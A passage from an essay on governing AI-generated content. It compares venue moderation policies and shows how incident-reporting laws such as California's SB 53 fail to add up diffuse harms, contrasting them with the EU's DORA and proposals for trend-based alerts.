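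Some venues resemble Törbel more than others. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, paused submissions on AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. Members of its moderation team and steering committee then drafted a new policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). Wikipedia's editors also wrote their own deletion rule. Google sets its policy alone, and site owners can only comply or appeal. arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, but its initial penalty, a one-year ban for a first offence, is not small.

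Ostrom's first condition is hard to meet on the web as a whole, because people can publish without joining anything. Even a well-run venue can push the problem elsewhere. In Nature, the founder of a peer-review company objects that banned researchers will post their work somewhere else. Dietterich agrees that platforms need to cooperate but doesn't think this obliges arXiv to accept bad papers. A shared list of banned authors would close some of the gaps, but it would also spread one venue's mistakes to all the others.

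### Laws that count one incident at a time

Laws on AI incidents often have the same gap as output-level rules. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria for reporting incidents on ten cases and compares the criteria with existing law. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding several incidents together. Its thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage.

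If 100 million people each lose half an hour a year to synthetic pages, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the loss also totals $1 billion. That loss wouldn't meet the threshold, because lost time isn't property damage and no single incident caused it. Gomez and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but likewise has no working method for detecting patterns.

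The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) handles this better by requiring banks and other financial firms to add up computer failures that have the same root cause. One of its thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. Six failures that each affect 20,000 different clients would fall below that threshold individually but exceed it together.

A similar rule for AI could combine the 5,000 wine-stain articles, which have one owner and one purpose. It is less clear what would connect 5,000 bloggers who use different models. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, assessors can group cases by a shared capability or context as well as by a technical fault, but a group defined that broadly might include almost everything people write with AI.

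They also identify harms that have no clear beginning or end, such as the gradual erosion of reliable information, and call them *standing conditions*. If a law required a report whenever such harm existed, reports would always be due. They propose watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do when they compare fraud losses with a normal level. For synthetic content, a regulator might have set an alert for any rise in prevalence of more than 6 percentage points a year. Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth passed that threshold after January 2025, rising from 4.6 to 8.1 points a year.

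Regulators would first have to agree on what to measure, which is why Gomez and colleagues put standard categories of harm before thresholds. Pew's estimate for English pages was far lower than that of Visokay and colleagues, partly because the two groups counted different things. Somebody would also need the power to respond to an alert, and no single company or publisher caused the rise in AI-generated content.
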